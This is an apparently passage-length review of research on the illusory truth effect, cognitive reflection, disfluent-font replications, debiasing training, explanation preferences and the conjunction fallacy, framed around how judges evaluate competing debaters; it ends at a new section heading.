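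Repetition increased belief in all seven studies, but none of these traits reliably predicted the size of the increase. The data were about 21 times as likely if intelligence was unrelated to the size of the increase as if the two were related. For CRT scores, which three of the studies measured, the ratio was about 8. Two studies did find that a preference for rational thinking was related to the size of the increase, but in opposite directions.

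The three studies with the CRT had each person rate only 16 to 20 statements. A difference between two averages of eight or ten ratings is a noisy measure of how strongly repetition affects someone, and noise makes any real correlation look smaller. Bowes and Fazio (2026), in *Does repetition increase perceived truth equally for conspiracy and trivia statements?*, partly address this problem by having 296 participants rate 72 statements, half of them conspiracy theories and half false trivia. Participants also completed an eight-question reflection test. More reflective people gave lower ratings overall, by about 0.06 points on a six-point scale for each question they got right. Repetition raised ratings by 0.08 points for conspiracy theories and 0.15 for trivia, and reflection made no detectable difference to that increase. Béna and colleagues had found the same in an earlier study.

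Reflective people tend to start out believing a false claim less than other people do, but hearing it again seems to increase their belief about as much as it does anyone else's.

### Why reflection might help with content but not with ease

Reflection works best when there is something to check. A reader can compare a headline with what she knows about the people in it, just as she can check her answer to the bat-and-ball problem by adding the two prices. A feeling of ease is harder to trace to its cause, so a reflective person may question a claim, find no fault with it, and not consider whether it feels right only because she read it ten minutes ago.

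This can't be the whole explanation, because De keersmaecker and colleagues found the same result with political headlines, which do have content to check. Bowes and Fazio think that repetition acts through a low-level process that deliberate reasoning doesn't affect. Or reflective people may notice that a repeated claim is easy to process and choose to trust that ease, which Reber and Unkelbach argued is usually reasonable.

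De keersmaecker and colleagues suggest that ability may have two opposite effects that cancel out. People with better memories may process a repeated statement more easily, which should increase the effect of repetition, but they may also rely less on that ease when they judge. Ly, Bernstein and Newman (2024) provide some support for the first of these effects in *An ongoing secondary task can reduce the illusory truth effect*. They gave people a distracting task, such as counting the vowels in a word, while they read or judged trivia. The effect of repetition was larger without the distraction. If the effect came simply from a lack of mental effort, distraction should have increased it.

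In Garcia-Marques and colleagues' experiment, students who judged carefully and had nothing else to remember were less affected by repetition. The distraction came only while students rated the statements, whereas some of Ly and colleagues' participants were already distracted when they first read them. Attention may therefore strengthen the effect of repetition when people first read a claim and weaken it when they judge the claim. To test this, researchers would have to vary attention separately at the two stages and compare people with high and low CRT scores at each.

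## Attempts to make people think harder

Reflective people tend to judge better than others, perhaps partly because they question their first answers. If so, getting other people to question theirs might improve their judgment too. Psychologists have tried to make people think harder by using hard-to-read typefaces, waiting times, instructions, money and lessons. Thinking harder can mean taking longer over a problem, doubting the first answer that comes to mind, or knowing how to find a better one, and a method can achieve one of these without the others.

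### Hard-to-read print

In 2007 Adam Alter and colleagues gave the CRT to 40 students at Princeton University. Half received it in clear black print and half in small, pale grey italics. Only 10% of the students with clear print solved all three problems, compared with 65% of those with hard-to-read print, as Collins (2025) recounts in *The study that just won’t die*. The average scores were 1.90 with clear print and 2.45 with hard-to-read print.

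Alter and colleagues proposed that the students took the difficulty of reading the page as a sign that the problems themselves were hard, and so distrusted the first answer that came to mind and thought more deeply. This explanation resembles the feelings-as-information theory, in which people can't always tell where a feeling of difficulty comes from. The explanation was plausible because people who think the CRT is difficult do score higher, though they may think so only because they have noticed the traps.

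If this were right, it would be an easy way to protect people from simple falsehoods. The result became famous. Meyer, Frederick and colleagues (2015), in *Disfluent Fonts Don't Help People Solve Math Problems*, counted citations of it in more than 133 academic articles and at least three bestselling books, including Daniel Kahneman's *Thinking, Fast and Slow*.

Meyer and colleagues then pooled the original experiment with 16 replications, 13 of which they had run themselves. Across all 7,367 participants, people averaged 1.43 correct answers with normal print and 1.42 with hard-to-read print. The 95% interval for the effect of hard print ran from 0.06 fewer correct answers to 0.05 more. None of the 16 replications found a reliable improvement. Too small a difference in readability doesn't explain the failure, because participants in the largest replication, which tested more than 5,000 people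 online, rated the hard print 3.7 for difficulty on a five-point scale and the normal print 1.8. That gap was wider than the one in the original study's check.

### How 40 people can produce so large an effect

When an experiment compares two groups of n people each, chance alone makes their averages differ. The typical size of that difference, in standard deviations, is:

standard error ≈ √(2 / n)

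With 20 people in each group, the standard error of the effect is about 0.32. A result usually counts as statistically significant when it is at least about twice the standard error, or 0.64 here. Any significant effect in an experiment this small will therefore look large, and Alter and colleagues' was 0.71. With about 3,700 people in each group, as in the pooled data, an effect of 0.05 would have been significant.

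Even if print makes no difference, about one experiment in 20 will reach significance by chance, so one significant result among 17 is about what we should expect. The results of the 17 experiments also varied no more than would be expected by chance.

The original difference came entirely from the widget problem, which 4 of 20 students solved in clear print and 16 of 20 in hard print. Hard print didn't help with the bat-and-ball problem, which 16 students solved in clear print and 15 in hard print. In a separate sample of 300 Princeton students, half solved the widget problem. Meyer and colleagues calculate that if the students with clear print had done as well as that sample, the overall result would have been far from significant (p = 0.36).

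Chance is an imperfect explanation, though, because if print made no difference, a gap as wide as 4 against 16 on any of the three problems would turn up in only about one in a thousand experiments. Something else may have been unusual about those 40 students or how they took the test, but if so, it didn't recur in the replications.

### Looking for people it might help

Before the pooled analysis, Valerie Thompson's group had found no overall effect of hard-to-read print but thought it might help people of high ability. Alter and two of his co-authors replied that many of Thompson's participants couldn't have solved the problems however long they thought. In *The role of answer fluency and perceptual fluency*, Thompson, Ackerman and colleagues (2013) answered that one of their samples had scored about as well as the Princeton students and still showed no overall benefit.

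Meyer and colleagues tested the ability explanation in several ways. Students at Yale scored 2.16 with normal print and 2.09 with hard print. Hard print didn't help people with high scores on an intelligence test or on the mathematics section of the SAT. In two experiments, participants had another try after learning that the tempting answers were wrong, and 2,145 of them then solved all three problems. More thought could clearly have helped these people the first time, but their original scores were almost the same with normal print (2.46) as with hard print (2.45). It also made no difference whether people took the test on paper or on a screen, in public, in a laboratory or online, or whether they had seen the problems before.

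Hard-to-read print slowed people down slightly, from about 50 seconds to 53 for the whole test. Some of the extra time may have gone to reading, but Thompson and colleagues found in their experiments that people also spent longer thinking. The extra thought didn't make them less confident or more likely to change their answers. Thompson and colleagues suggest that most people used it to justify the answer they already had.

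They also distinguish the ease of reading a problem from the ease with which an answer comes to mind. In their experiments, hard-to-read print didn't weaken the link between answering quickly and feeling right. The typeface doesn't change how soon "10 cents" occurs to people. If this is correct, changing the print was unlikely to make a simple falsehood less appealing, because the appeal comes from how easily the answer comes to mind and not from how easy the text is to read.

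### Other tests of hard print

Alter and colleagues had also tried hard-to-read print with syllogisms, arguments in which a conclusion is supposed to follow from two premises. The 41 students solved 64% of the moderately difficult syllogisms in hard-to-read print and 42% in clear print. These results leave out four of the six syllogisms the students were given, because the researchers considered them too easy or too hard to show an effect.

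Klein and colleagues (2018) found no such benefit in *Many Labs 2*, a project in which many laboratories repeated published experiments. The 2,580 people whose testing conditions best matched the original averaged 1.10 correct answers with hard-to-read print and 1.13 with clear print. The full sample of 6,935 also showed no benefit, as did an analysis of only the two syllogisms Alter and colleagues had used. According to Collins, forecasters had put the chance of a successful replication at 42% in a survey and 32% in a prediction market.

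Perhaps hard-to-read print did make people think harder, but they lacked the mathematical skill to benefit. Sirota, Theodoropoulou and Juanchich (2021), in *Disfluent fonts do not help people to solve math and non-math problems*, gave 310 people both the numerical CRT and a non-mathematical verbal version. Hard-to-read print did not improve performance on either test, regardless of people's numerical skill. When the researchers combined their result with earlier ones, the average effect was g = −0.01.

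The best remaining evidence for hard-to-read print concerns framing, the tendency to prefer a safe option when a choice is described in terms of lives saved and a gamble when the same choice is described in terms of deaths. Korn, Ries and colleagues (2017), in *A hard-to-read font reduces the framing effect in a large sample*, tested 732 people online. The wording changed the share choosing the safe option by 32 percentage points in clear print and by 20 in hard print, but this reduction was only modestly significant (p = 0.02, one-sided test). In their previous experiment, with 271 people, the wording had mattered more in hard print on all four questions, though the difference was not reliable. They also found no benefit from hard print on seven reasoning problems.

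People still repeat the original claim. Collins found it in a 2025 *Harvard Business Review* article, which suggested that harder-to-read text would help people catch errors in AI-generated transcripts. By then the original paper had 1,442 citations, and the two main papers reporting failed replications had 349 and 139.

### Asking for thought directly

An open request might make people reason better even if a subtle hint doesn't. Isler and Yilmaz (2022), in *How to activate intuitive and reflective thinking in behavior research*, compared a wide range of methods in one experiment with 3,667 people in the UK. Everyone answered five questions that have tempting wrong answers, including three from the CRT. The table compares groups of about 200 people with the control participants, who averaged 2.24 correct answers.

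| What participants had to do | Effect on correct answers (d) |
|---|---|
| Wait at least 10 seconds before answering | −0.01 |
| Wait at least 20 seconds before answering | 0.02 |
| Rely on reason rather than emotion | 0.01 |
| First describe a time when careful reasoning had worked | 0.06 |
| Earn £0.20 for each correct answer | 0.18 |
| Explain each answer in writing | 0.19 |
| Complete a short training on common biases | 0.31 |
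| Complete a longer training on common biases | 0.58 |
| Answer within 10 seconds | −0.38 |
| Answer within 5 seconds | −0.46 |

Taking longer didn't help by itself. People who had to wait 20 seconds spent a median of 28 seconds on each question, about 50% longer than people who simply took the test, and did no better. People who were hurried did worse, so some time is necessary, but most people already take as much time as they can use.

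This also affects how to interpret experiments that ask for a quick answer and then a considered one. In Isler and Yilmaz's test of this method, people's second answers were clearly better than their first, but not reliably better than the answers of people who responded once without a deadline. Answering again seems only to have undone the harm of hurrying.

Paying people and asking them for reasons each had a small effect, reliable against only one of the two control groups. Writing explanations reduced the number of unusual mistakes, such as answering 1 cent to the bat-and-ball problem. People who give the tempting answer, 10 cents, can usually write a sentence explaining why they believe it, and the drop in tempting mistakes was too small to rule out chance.

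Sirota, Theodoropoulou and Juanchich found that simply telling people to pay attention to the verbal CRT problems and reflect on them substantially increased the number they solved. This result may differ from Isler and Yilmaz's because the problems were different. A person who stops to think about a verbal problem usually knows enough to solve it, whereas the bat-and-ball problem also requires setting up the calculation.

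The longer training raised the average score from 2.24 to 3.17 out of five. Participants answered three questions that illustrated different biases, learned the correct answers and why people miss them, and summarized what they had learned. The training didn't teach them how to calculate the price of a ball. It may have worked because they had just seen their own intuitions fail. Participants also saw a reminder on every question to reconsider their first answer, but people in the waiting groups saw a similar reminder and didn't improve.

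### Doubt without a better answer

In *Rationally Irrational*, Sirota, Juanchich and Holford (2023) tested what happens when people have good reason to doubt an answer. They gave 1,210 people ten problems. One said that Mary's father has five daughters, four of whom are called Nana, Nene, Nini and Nono, and asked for the fifth daughter's name. The answer is Mary, but Nunu is tempting.

Participants then unexpectedly had to answer the same problems again. Some received a hint for each problem that the most common wrong answer was wrong. Some could earn £0.10 for each correct answer, and some had both the hint and the money. Among participants who hadn't looked anything up, the average share of initial mistakes that people corrected was:

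| | No payment | Payment for correct answers |
|---|---|---|
| No hint | 13% | 16% |
| Hint that the common answer is wrong | 23% | 27% |

The hint helped much more than the money, but people still left about three-quarters of their mistakes uncorrected. The hint gave no direct warning about roughly a third of the mistakes, because they weren't the common ones. Without a hint, a second attempt made people about 7 points more confident, on a 100-point scale, about problems they had originally got wrong, a much larger increase than their few corrections would seem to justify.

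Sirota, Juanchich and Holford explain the results with a model of when mental effort is worthwhile. In a simplified form:

value of trying again = (chance of finding the right answer × benefit of being right) − cost of the effort

Paying people raises the benefit of thinking harder, and a hint shows them that their current effort hasn't been enough. Neither has much effect if a person has almost no chance of finding the right answer. Under the model, people may also knowingly leave a mistake uncorrected because fixing it is too much trouble. In further experiments, where some participants received the correct answer with a full explanation, people still made fewer corrections when correcting took more work.

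People often lack a method for solving the numerical problems. In Meyer and colleagues' experiments, only 40% of participants solved all three CRT problems even when given hints. *Adieu Bias* cites similar evidence that telling people only whether they are right or wrong doesn't, on average, improve their accuracy on the bat-and-ball problem. The paper suggests that people often sense a mistake but don't know how to reach the solution.

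### Teaching the solution

Explaining the solution gives these people what they lack. In *From bias to sound intuiting*, Boissin, Caparos and colleagues (2021) used a few practice problems to explain the logic of the bat-and-ball problem to participants. Afterwards, most participants got new versions right in their quick first answers. They no longer had to think to correct a mistake, so the training had changed their intuitions. The benefit lasted at least two months.

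*Debiasing System 1* reports equally lasting results for base-rate neglect, the error in the disease-test problem, and for the conjunction fallacy, in which people judge "A and B" more probable than "A" alone. *Logical intuitions or matching heuristics* cites experiments in which people did better on the bat-and-ball problem after solving an algebra problem with the same structure, but it describes the wider evidence on training as contradictory. Some people also stay biased after a single session, so *Boosting debiasing* tested repeated training.

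These lessons cover kinds of problems that psychologists have studied for decades. Such lessons cannot prepare a judge for a mistake that nobody has foreseen. In a debate, the honest debater would have to explain the solution on the spot, against an opponent who has an incentive to make the explanation look wrong.

### Judging accuracy at first exposure

People often can't reason their way to whether a trivia or advertising claim is true, so a method for finding a better answer is of little use. However, Ye and colleagues found in a meta-analysis that repetition hardly affects people who judge a claim's truth when they first read it.

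Bell, Nadarevic and colleagues (2025) tested this in *The illusory-truth effect and its absence under accuracy-focused processing are robust*. They used the usual two-phase design, with statements about invented products and about a minute of arithmetic between the phases. In the first experiment, 527 people only read the statements in the first phase, and they later rated repeated statements as truer than new ones. In the second, 519 people judged each statement's truth when they first read it, and repetition made no detectable difference to their later ratings. Bell and colleagues didn't randomly assign people to reading or judging, but the two samples were large and similar, and the result agrees with earlier experiments.

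Bell and colleagues considered two explanations. The first was that people who judge accuracy might form an impression of how trustworthy the whole list is and apply it to anything they recognise from it. Repetition should then have raised belief when most of the statements were labelled "study" and lowered it when most were labelled "advertising", but the proportion of advertising made no reliable difference. Bell and colleagues therefore prefer the second explanation, that people attach a mental "true" or "false" to each statement and sometimes remember it later. In line with this, statements labelled as advertising seemed slightly less true at the end of the second experiment, but not reliably so in the first.

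The same results suggest that a label does little if people don't use it to reach a judgment. Other warnings have had mixed success. Bell and colleagues cite research in which a note that fact-checkers disputed a headline didn't fully remove the effect of repetition. Telling people that every statement they had read earlier was false did change how they interpreted the feeling of ease. Such a complete warning is rarely available outside a laboratory. No one could give it to a debate judge, because anyone who already knew which statements were false wouldn't need the judge.

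The protection people gain by judging a claim's accuracy fades within days, probably because they forget their first judgments. The benefit of training in how to solve a problem lasts longer, presumably because people can apply the method without remembering any particular answer.

An early judgment also doesn't have to be correct to have this effect. The products in Bell and colleagues' experiments didn't exist, so participants couldn't tell which claims were true, and the experiments can't show that judging early made anyone more accurate. If people do remember their first verdicts, someone who accepts a simple falsehood on first hearing may later rely on that verdict instead of the feeling of ease and still be wrong.

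## When people prefer simple explanations and when they prefer complex ones

Debaters explain their answers, so a judge also has to decide which explanation is better. Psychologists have studied this by asking people to choose between rival explanations or to rate how satisfying an explanation is. In laboratory tasks with a few possible causes, people often choose explanations with fewer causes than the evidence supports, but when they rate explanations of real events, they often prefer more causes and more detail.

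### One disease or two

Lombrozo (2007), in *Simplicity and probability in causal explanation*, asked students to imagine being doctors on a planet with 750 aliens. One alien, Treda, has purple spots and sore "minttels", an invented body part. Tritchet's syndrome always causes both symptoms, Morad's disease always causes only the soreness, and a Humel infection always causes only the spots. The students had to choose the most satisfying explanation of Treda's symptoms. When they didn't know how common the diseases were, 96% chose Tritchet's syndrome alone.

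That choice makes sense if the three diseases are about equally rare, since an alien is then less likely to have two of them than one. Lombrozo therefore told another 144 students how many aliens had each disease. Suppose 50 have Tritchet's syndrome, 250 have Morad's disease and 220 have a Humel infection. If Morad's disease and Humel infections occur independently, then:

P(Tritchet's) = 50/750 ≈ 0.067, or 50 aliens

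P(Morad's and Humel) = 250/750 × 220/750 ≈ 0.098, or about 73 aliens

The two-disease explanation is about 1.5 times as probable as the single-disease one, but 61% of the students who saw these numbers chose the single disease. Each student saw one of eight sets of numbers, five of which are in the table. In every set, the single disease affected 50 aliens.

| Aliens with each of the other two diseases | Expected number with both | Students choosing the single disease |
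|---|---|---|
| 50 and 50 | 3 | 94% |
| 195 and 214 | 56 | 89% |
| 250 and 220 | 73 | 61% |
| 268 and 280 | 100 | 67% |
| 610 and 620 | 504 | 39% |

Each percentage comes from only 18 students, so it is imprecise. Across all eight sets, the students responded to the numbers about as strongly as they should have, but they favored the single disease. The two-disease explanation had to be about four times as probable as the single disease (95% interval from 2.3 to 6) before students were evenly split.

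Most of the students could have done the calculation, since 69% combined two probabilities correctly on a separate problem. But these students were hardly more likely than the others to choose the two-disease explanation. About half of all the students justified their choice by saying it was more probable, so many seem to have treated simplicity as a sign that an explanation was true.

Students' preference for the single disease nearly disappeared when Lombrozo did the calculation for them. Of 24 who were also told that about 73 aliens had both diseases, only 17% chose the single disease. Asking for the "most likely" explanation instead of the "most satisfying" one made less difference. Of another 24 students, who were asked this without the extra number, 46% chose the single disease, which isn't reliably below the 61% who chose it under the original question.

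Choosing a simple explanation can also distort a person's memory of the evidence in its favour. In another of Lombrozo's experiments, students watched screens of aliens being tested instead of reading totals. When the single disease was only half as probable as the pair, students who had chosen it estimated that 19% of the aliens had it, while those who had chosen the pair estimated 8%. The true figure was 7%. Pacer and Lombrozo, in *Ockham's Razor Cuts to the Root*, varied the order of the questions to find out whether the choice or the distorted memory came first. Where the evidence didn't favour the simpler explanation, people who chose it misremembered the evidence more if they chose before estimating.

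### Four meanings of "simple"

An explanation can be simple because it includes few causes, because it leaves few causes unexplained, because it is short or because it is easy to read. An unexplained cause is one that the explanation doesn't attribute to anything else. These four meanings often go together, but they needn't. Here are four ways to explain why a patient is exhausted and losing weight, adapted from an example of Pacer and Lombrozo's:

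| Explanation | Causes | Unexplained causes | Words | Easy to read |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chronic fatigue syndrome | 1 | 1 | 3 | Yes |
| Myalgic encephalomyelitis (the same illness) | 1 | 1 | 2 | No |
| Insomnia and loss of appetite | 2 | 2 | 5 | Yes |
| Depression, which caused insomnia and loss of appetite | 3 | 1 | 8 | Yes |

The shortest explanation is the hardest to read. The explanation that includes depression has the most words and the most causes, but it leaves fewer causes unexplained than one that cites only insomnia and loss of appetite.

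Pacer and Lombrozo tested whether people prefer explanations with fewer causes in total or fewer unexplained causes. For some of their 36 participants, two diseases together produced an alien's symptoms, and a third disease could have caused them both. Of these participants, 83% preferred the explanation that included the third disease, which had three causes instead of two but left only one unexplained. For the other participants, one disease produced the symptoms and another could have caused it, so both explanations left one cause unexplained. In this group, 44% chose the explanation with the extra disease, about what we would expect if people were indifferent. A larger experiment with 291 people, who also saw how often the diseases occurred together, gave similar results. About half the people recruited for each experiment failed checks that they had read the instructions properly, so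 the results describe fairly careful readers.

People therefore seem to dislike unexplained causes more than long chains of causes. That may be sensible, since Chu and Tenenbaum built a model in which probability can account for the preferences Pacer and Lombrozo found, without any added liking for simplicity.

Ease of processing may explain some of the preference for fewer causes. In *Re-Evaluating the Role of Simplicity in Explanation Evaluations*, the preference disappeared when the researchers described the complex explanation more accessibly, or when participants had already seen several similar problems, even though the number of causes stayed the same. This fits with Lombrozo's finding that students mostly chose the two-disease explanation once they knew how many aliens had both diseases. An explanation with two causes usually takes more effort to think about, so an experiment that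 varies only the number of causes can't show whether people prefer fewer causes or explanations that are easier to process.

*Simplicity is Used to Promote Accuracy (vs. Efficiency) in Explanation Evaluations* reports two studies with 766 participants. People used simplicity more when their goal was accuracy than when it was efficiency, which is the opposite of what would be expected if they favoured simple explanations just to save effort. Those who used simplicity also made slower but more accurate judgments. Some people may therefore use simplicity deliberately, as a rule of reasoning, while others just find one explanation easier to think about.

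### When complexity looks like a better fit

A simple explanation may leave out some of the evidence. Johnson, Valenti and Keil (2019), in *Simplicity and Complexity Preferences in Causal Explanation*, illustrate the trade-off with a plane crash. Either the landing system failed, or a wing and an engine both failed. Bayes' theorem compares the two explanations like this:

odds after the evidence = odds before the evidence × (fit of the landing-system explanation / fit of the wing-and-engine explanation)

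The fit of an explanation is the probability of the evidence if that explanation is true. Suppose each kind of failure has a 1 in 1,000 chance of happening, independently of the others. The landing system then starts as the favourite by 1,000 to 1, since the chance of a wing and an engine both failing is one in a million. Either explanation would account for a crash. But suppose there was also black smoke coming from the engine beforehand, and that a landing-system failure would produce both smoke and a crash only once in 10,000 times, while the double failure always would:

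1,000 × (1/10,000) / 1 = 1/10

The complex explanation is now ten times as likely as the simple one.

People rarely know such numbers. Johnson and colleagues propose that people instead use two opposing rules of thumb, which they call opponent heuristics. An explanation with fewer causes seems more probable before people consider the evidence, while one with more causes seems to fit the evidence better. To test this, they asked 71 people about invented diseases in elves and other imaginary creatures, without saying how common the diseases were or how often they caused symptoms. People answered on a scale from −5 (the creature with one disease) to 5 (the creature with two). They leaned towards the creature with one disease when asked which they would be more likely to come across (−2.19), and towards the one with two when asked which was more likely to develop both symptoms (1.41).

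If this account is right, people should favour simplicity less when causes don't always produce their effects, because it is then less clear how well each explanation fits. Johnson and colleagues found an average preference of −3.81 on the same scale when diseases always produced their symptoms. The preference weakened to between −3.00 and −2.48 when diseases produced their symptoms only sometimes, though the researchers had chosen the numbers so that both explanations fitted about equally well. People also favoured single causes less for social matters, such as a volleyball team's good teamwork, than for physical ones, such as oscillating ultraviolet waves. They still favoured single causes on average, so complexity's apparent advantage in fit weakened the preference without reversing it.

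One part of this account is in dispute. In *Re-Evaluating the Role of Simplicity*, participants estimated how probable each explanation was before considering the evidence, and mathematical errors made their estimates too favourable to the complex one. Participants in Johnson and colleagues' experiment on elves had no numbers to work with, so they couldn't have made the same errors. The two results could both be right if people rely on a feeling about simplicity when they have no numbers and miscalculate when they do.

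### Explanations of real events

People often prefer more complex explanations for events they might read about in the news. *Explanatory preferences for complexity matching* (Lim and Oppenheimer, 2020) describes experiments that Jeffrey Zemla and colleagues published in 2017. One question was why China's population wasn't falling after 35 years of the one-child policy. Some people read that ethnic minorities and rural families were exempt. Others read that people were living longer and that wealthier couples could pay the fine. A third group read both explanations together, and on questions like this one, people preferred the combined version. Zemla and colleagues also collected explanations from websites such as Reddit, and found that people considered an explanation better when they considered it more complex.

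This contradicts Lombrozo's results less directly than it seems to. If Treda has Tritchet's syndrome, there is no need to suppose she has anything else, so the rival explanations compete, whereas each explanation for China's population may account for part of the trend. The raters also judged how good an explanation was, not which of two was true. A combined explanation covers more but is less likely to be correct in every part, and storytellers can exploit this conflict by adding vivid details.

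Explanations with more causes also leave more room to describe mechanisms, meaning how a cause produces its effect. In five experiments, Zemla and colleagues (2023) found that people's preference for few causes weakens when explanations include mechanisms. They think the extra information gives people a fuller picture and a greater sense of understanding. The alien problems include almost no mechanisms. For example, they don't explain how Tritchet's syndrome makes minttels sore.

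Lim and Oppenheimer propose that people want an explanation to be about as complex as the event it explains. In one study, 286 people read about events such as a university having a good year, described with either one or three details. They rated how complex a satisfying explanation would need to be on a nine-point scale, and their ratings averaged 5.59 for events with three details and 4.95 for those with one. In another study, the number of details stayed the same, but people expected a more complex explanation for a mixture of good and bad news than for news that was all good or all bad.

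The evidence that people want an explanation's complexity to match the event's is weaker when they rate actual explanations. Lim and Oppenheimer had 523 people rate explanations that earlier participants had written. Each extra point of complexity raised satisfaction by 0.52 points for complex events and 0.24 points for simple ones. If people wanted a match, extra complexity should have made explanations of simple events less satisfying, at least beyond some point. The explanations that seemed complex described one or two causes in greater depth rather than adding more causes, so people may have been responding to length or detail.

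Other experiments suggest that simplicity is especially attractive in problems like Lombrozo's. *Causal Structure and Probability Information Modulate the Preference for Simple Explanations* compared three arrangements of causes in a study with 544 adults. The preference for simplicity was strongest when one or two causes had to explain two separate effects, as with Treda. It was modest when the causes explained a single effect, and it reversed in the third arrangement. *Why We're Wired to Love Simple Solutions*, from Neuroscience News, describes seven experiments with 2,820 participants. People preferred simple explanations when they had no statistics about how common or reliable the causes were, but with statistics the preference often shrank and reversed.

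### Irrelevant science

If detail makes explanations satisfying, irrelevant detail might too. In 2008 Deena Weisberg and colleagues gave people short explanations of psychological findings. Some were good, and others were circular, merely restating the finding. Half the explanations also mentioned a brain area or brain scans, which added nothing to their logic. One finding was that people who know a fact overestimate how many others know it. The circular explanation was that people make mistakes when judging what others know, and the version that mentioned the brain added that the frontal lobes were involved.

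People without training in neuroscience found the circular explanations considerably more satisfying when the explanations mentioned the brain. So did students who had taken a course in cognitive neuroscience, but experts did not. Several groups have since replicated the effect. Lim and Oppenheimer mention a similar effect of mathematics, which Kimmo Eriksson reported in 2012 after adding a meaningless equation to research summaries.

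In ten experiments with nearly 2,000 people, Robert Michael, Eryn Newman and colleagues (2013) found that adding a picture of a brain to a science article had almost no effect on how convincing people found it. They were trying to repeat a well-known 2008 study, which had reported that such a picture made an article more convincing. Their result suggests that irrelevant neuroscience in the text makes an explanation more convincing because it sounds like part of the explanation, which a picture doesn't.

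Weisberg, Jordan Taylor and Emily Hopkins (2015) tested whether explanations that mention neuroscience are more satisfying only because they are longer. Longer explanations were more satisfying, but mentioning neuroscience had an additional effect. Plain references to the brain worked as well as technical terms. In their second study, people saw a good explanation and a bad one side by side. They usually picked the good one, except when only the bad one mentioned neuroscience. In 2016 the same researchers found a similar effect in other sciences when an explanation mentioned smaller parts or more basic processes, such as chemistry in an explanation of biology. People may reasonably expect such information to be useful, since it often is, and then fail to notice when it isn't.

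### When fewer causes are a good bet

Preferring fewer causes is reasonable when the causes are rare, about equally common, independent of each other and equally good at explaining the evidence. Rarity matters more than it might seem, as Vrantsidis and Lombrozo show in *Inside Ockham's Razor*. They use the example of an antique clock that runs slow and skips hours. Misplaced spring-plugs (A) would cause both problems, while worn gears (B) would make it slow and a winding malfunction (C) would make it skip. Suppose that each fault has the same probability p, that the faults are independent, and that the choice is between A alone and B and C without A:

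P(A alone) = p × (1 − p) × (1 − p)

P(B and C without A) = p × p × (1 − p)

The ratio of the single fault's probability to the pair's is (1 − p) / p. If each fault is present in 20% of clocks, the single fault is four times as likely as the pair. If each is present in 80%, the pair is four times as likely, because a clock with only the single fault would have to lack two very common faults.

In three studies with 982 people, Vrantsidis and Lombrozo used explanations that stated which faults were absent. People tended to ignore the absent faults, which could lead them to prefer the simple explanation even when it was less probable. They did so less when the problem drew attention to absent causes, for example because the effects could occur only if those causes were absent.

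The same distinction affects how to read Lombrozo's alien experiment. She counted every alien with Tritchet's syndrome, whatever else it had, and the students' justifications suggest they understood the options this way too. If the options had meant "only this disease" and "only these two", the last row of the table would be far more lopsided, with fewer than 2 of the 750 aliens having the single disease alone and about 471 having exactly the other two.

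Preferring an explanation with fewer causes is an error when a person has good information that a more complex one is more probable, or when the simpler one leaves some of the evidence unexplained. Preferring a complex explanation can be just as mistaken, because extra causes improve an explanation only if they are real and help to account for the event. People who rate everyday explanations often have no way to check either condition.

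### Back to the disease test

A positive result on the disease test has two possible explanations. Either the patient is ill, or she is healthy and the test was wrong. Each involves one cause, so a preference for fewer causes doesn't clearly favour either. But suppose people regard a testing error as an unnecessary complication, and treat illness as four times as likely as it is, as Lombrozo's students did with the single disease. Among the 100,000 people in the example, there are 99 true positives and 999 false ones, so their answer would be:

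(4 × 99) / (4 × 99 + 999) = 396 / 1,395 ≈ 28%

That is three times the correct figure but still far below 99%, so a preference for fewer causes can't explain the usual mistake. The 99% answer is simpler only in that its justification is shorter.

The experiments conflict about which justification people would find more convincing. If judges have to combine the numbers themselves, they may choose 99% because it is easier to reach, as many of Lombrozo's students avoided multiplying two probabilities. If they respond as people do to everyday explanations, they may prefer the longer account, which shows where the 999 false alarms come from. The debater defending 9% would benefit from stating the final counts, 99 ill people and 999 healthy ones, because Lombrozo's students mostly gave up the simpler explanation once they had the equivalent number for their problem.

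The debater defending 99% could also explain in detail how the test detects a protein in the blood and why it is so rarely wrong. All of this could be true, but she still wouldn't have said how rare the disease is. In Weisberg, Taylor and Hopkins' experiment, people failed to pick the better explanation when only the worse one contained irrelevant science. Adding such detail can make a liar's answer look thorough, though it loses some of the advantage of being short.

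## How added detail makes a story more convincing

Debaters can also add details they have guessed or made up. Each one is another thing that could be false, yet people often find the story more likely because of it.

### Why a detail can't make a claim more probable

According to the conjunction rule of probability theory, two things can't be more likely to be true together than either is by itself:

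P(A and B) ≤ P(B)

Every case in which A and B are both true is also a case in which B is true. If 5 women in a group of 100 are bank tellers, there may be five feminist bank tellers in the group, or fewer, but not six. The same reasoning in symbols is:

P(B) = P(A and B) + P(B without A)

The last term can't be negative, so P(A and B) can't be larger than P(B). This holds whether or not A and B are related, and whatever evidence a person has.

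Small doubts add up quickly. Suppose a story has five independent details, each 90% likely to be true. The probability that all five are true is:

0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 ≈ 0.59

If a story has five independent details, each 90% likely to be true, there is a 41% chance that at least one is false, even if a listener finds every one believable. The details of real stories are rarely independent, so the general method is to multiply together the probability of each detail given that the earlier ones are true. For five details at 90% each, the probability that the whole story is true can be as low as 50%, if no two details are ever false together, or as high as 90%, if they are always true or false together. Details that tend to be true together therefore lower a story's probability less, but adding a detail can never raise it.

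### Linda the bank teller

Tversky and Kahneman (1983), in *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning*, gave students a description of Linda, who is 31, single, outspoken and very bright. She studied philosophy, cared deeply about discrimination and took part in anti-nuclear demonstrations. The students judged whether Linda was more likely to be a bank teller, or a bank teller who is active in the feminist movement. Of 142 students, 85% chose the second option, committing the conjunction fallacy.

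Tversky and Kahneman then tried what they call "increasingly desperate manipulations" to get people to follow the rule:

| Task | Participants | Share committing the fallacy |
|---|---|---|
| Rank eight statements about Linda, including these two | 88 | 89% |
| Choose the more probable of the two | 142 | 85% |
| Rate each from 1 to 9 | 119 | 82% |
| Rate them, with the first reworded as "a bank teller whether or not she is active in the feminist movement" | 75 | 57% |
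| Choose which to bet on for an imaginary $10 | 60 | 56% |
| Rate each from 1 to 9, after taking several statistics courses | 64 | 36% |

When Tversky and Kahneman left out the description and called Linda only a "31-year-old woman", almost everyone followed the conjunction rule, so people can apply it in at least some cases.

In another version, 58 students read an argument for each answer and picked the more convincing one. The valid argument was that every feminist bank teller is a bank teller, but some bank tellers aren't feminists and Linda could be one of them. The invalid argument was that Linda resembles an active feminist more than she resembles a bank teller. 65% of the students chose the invalid argument. But when 88 students compared a similar pair of arguments about rolls of a coloured die, 76% chose the valid one. Tversky and Kahneman think gambling makes people consider when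 each bet would pay off.

### Experts and their scenarios

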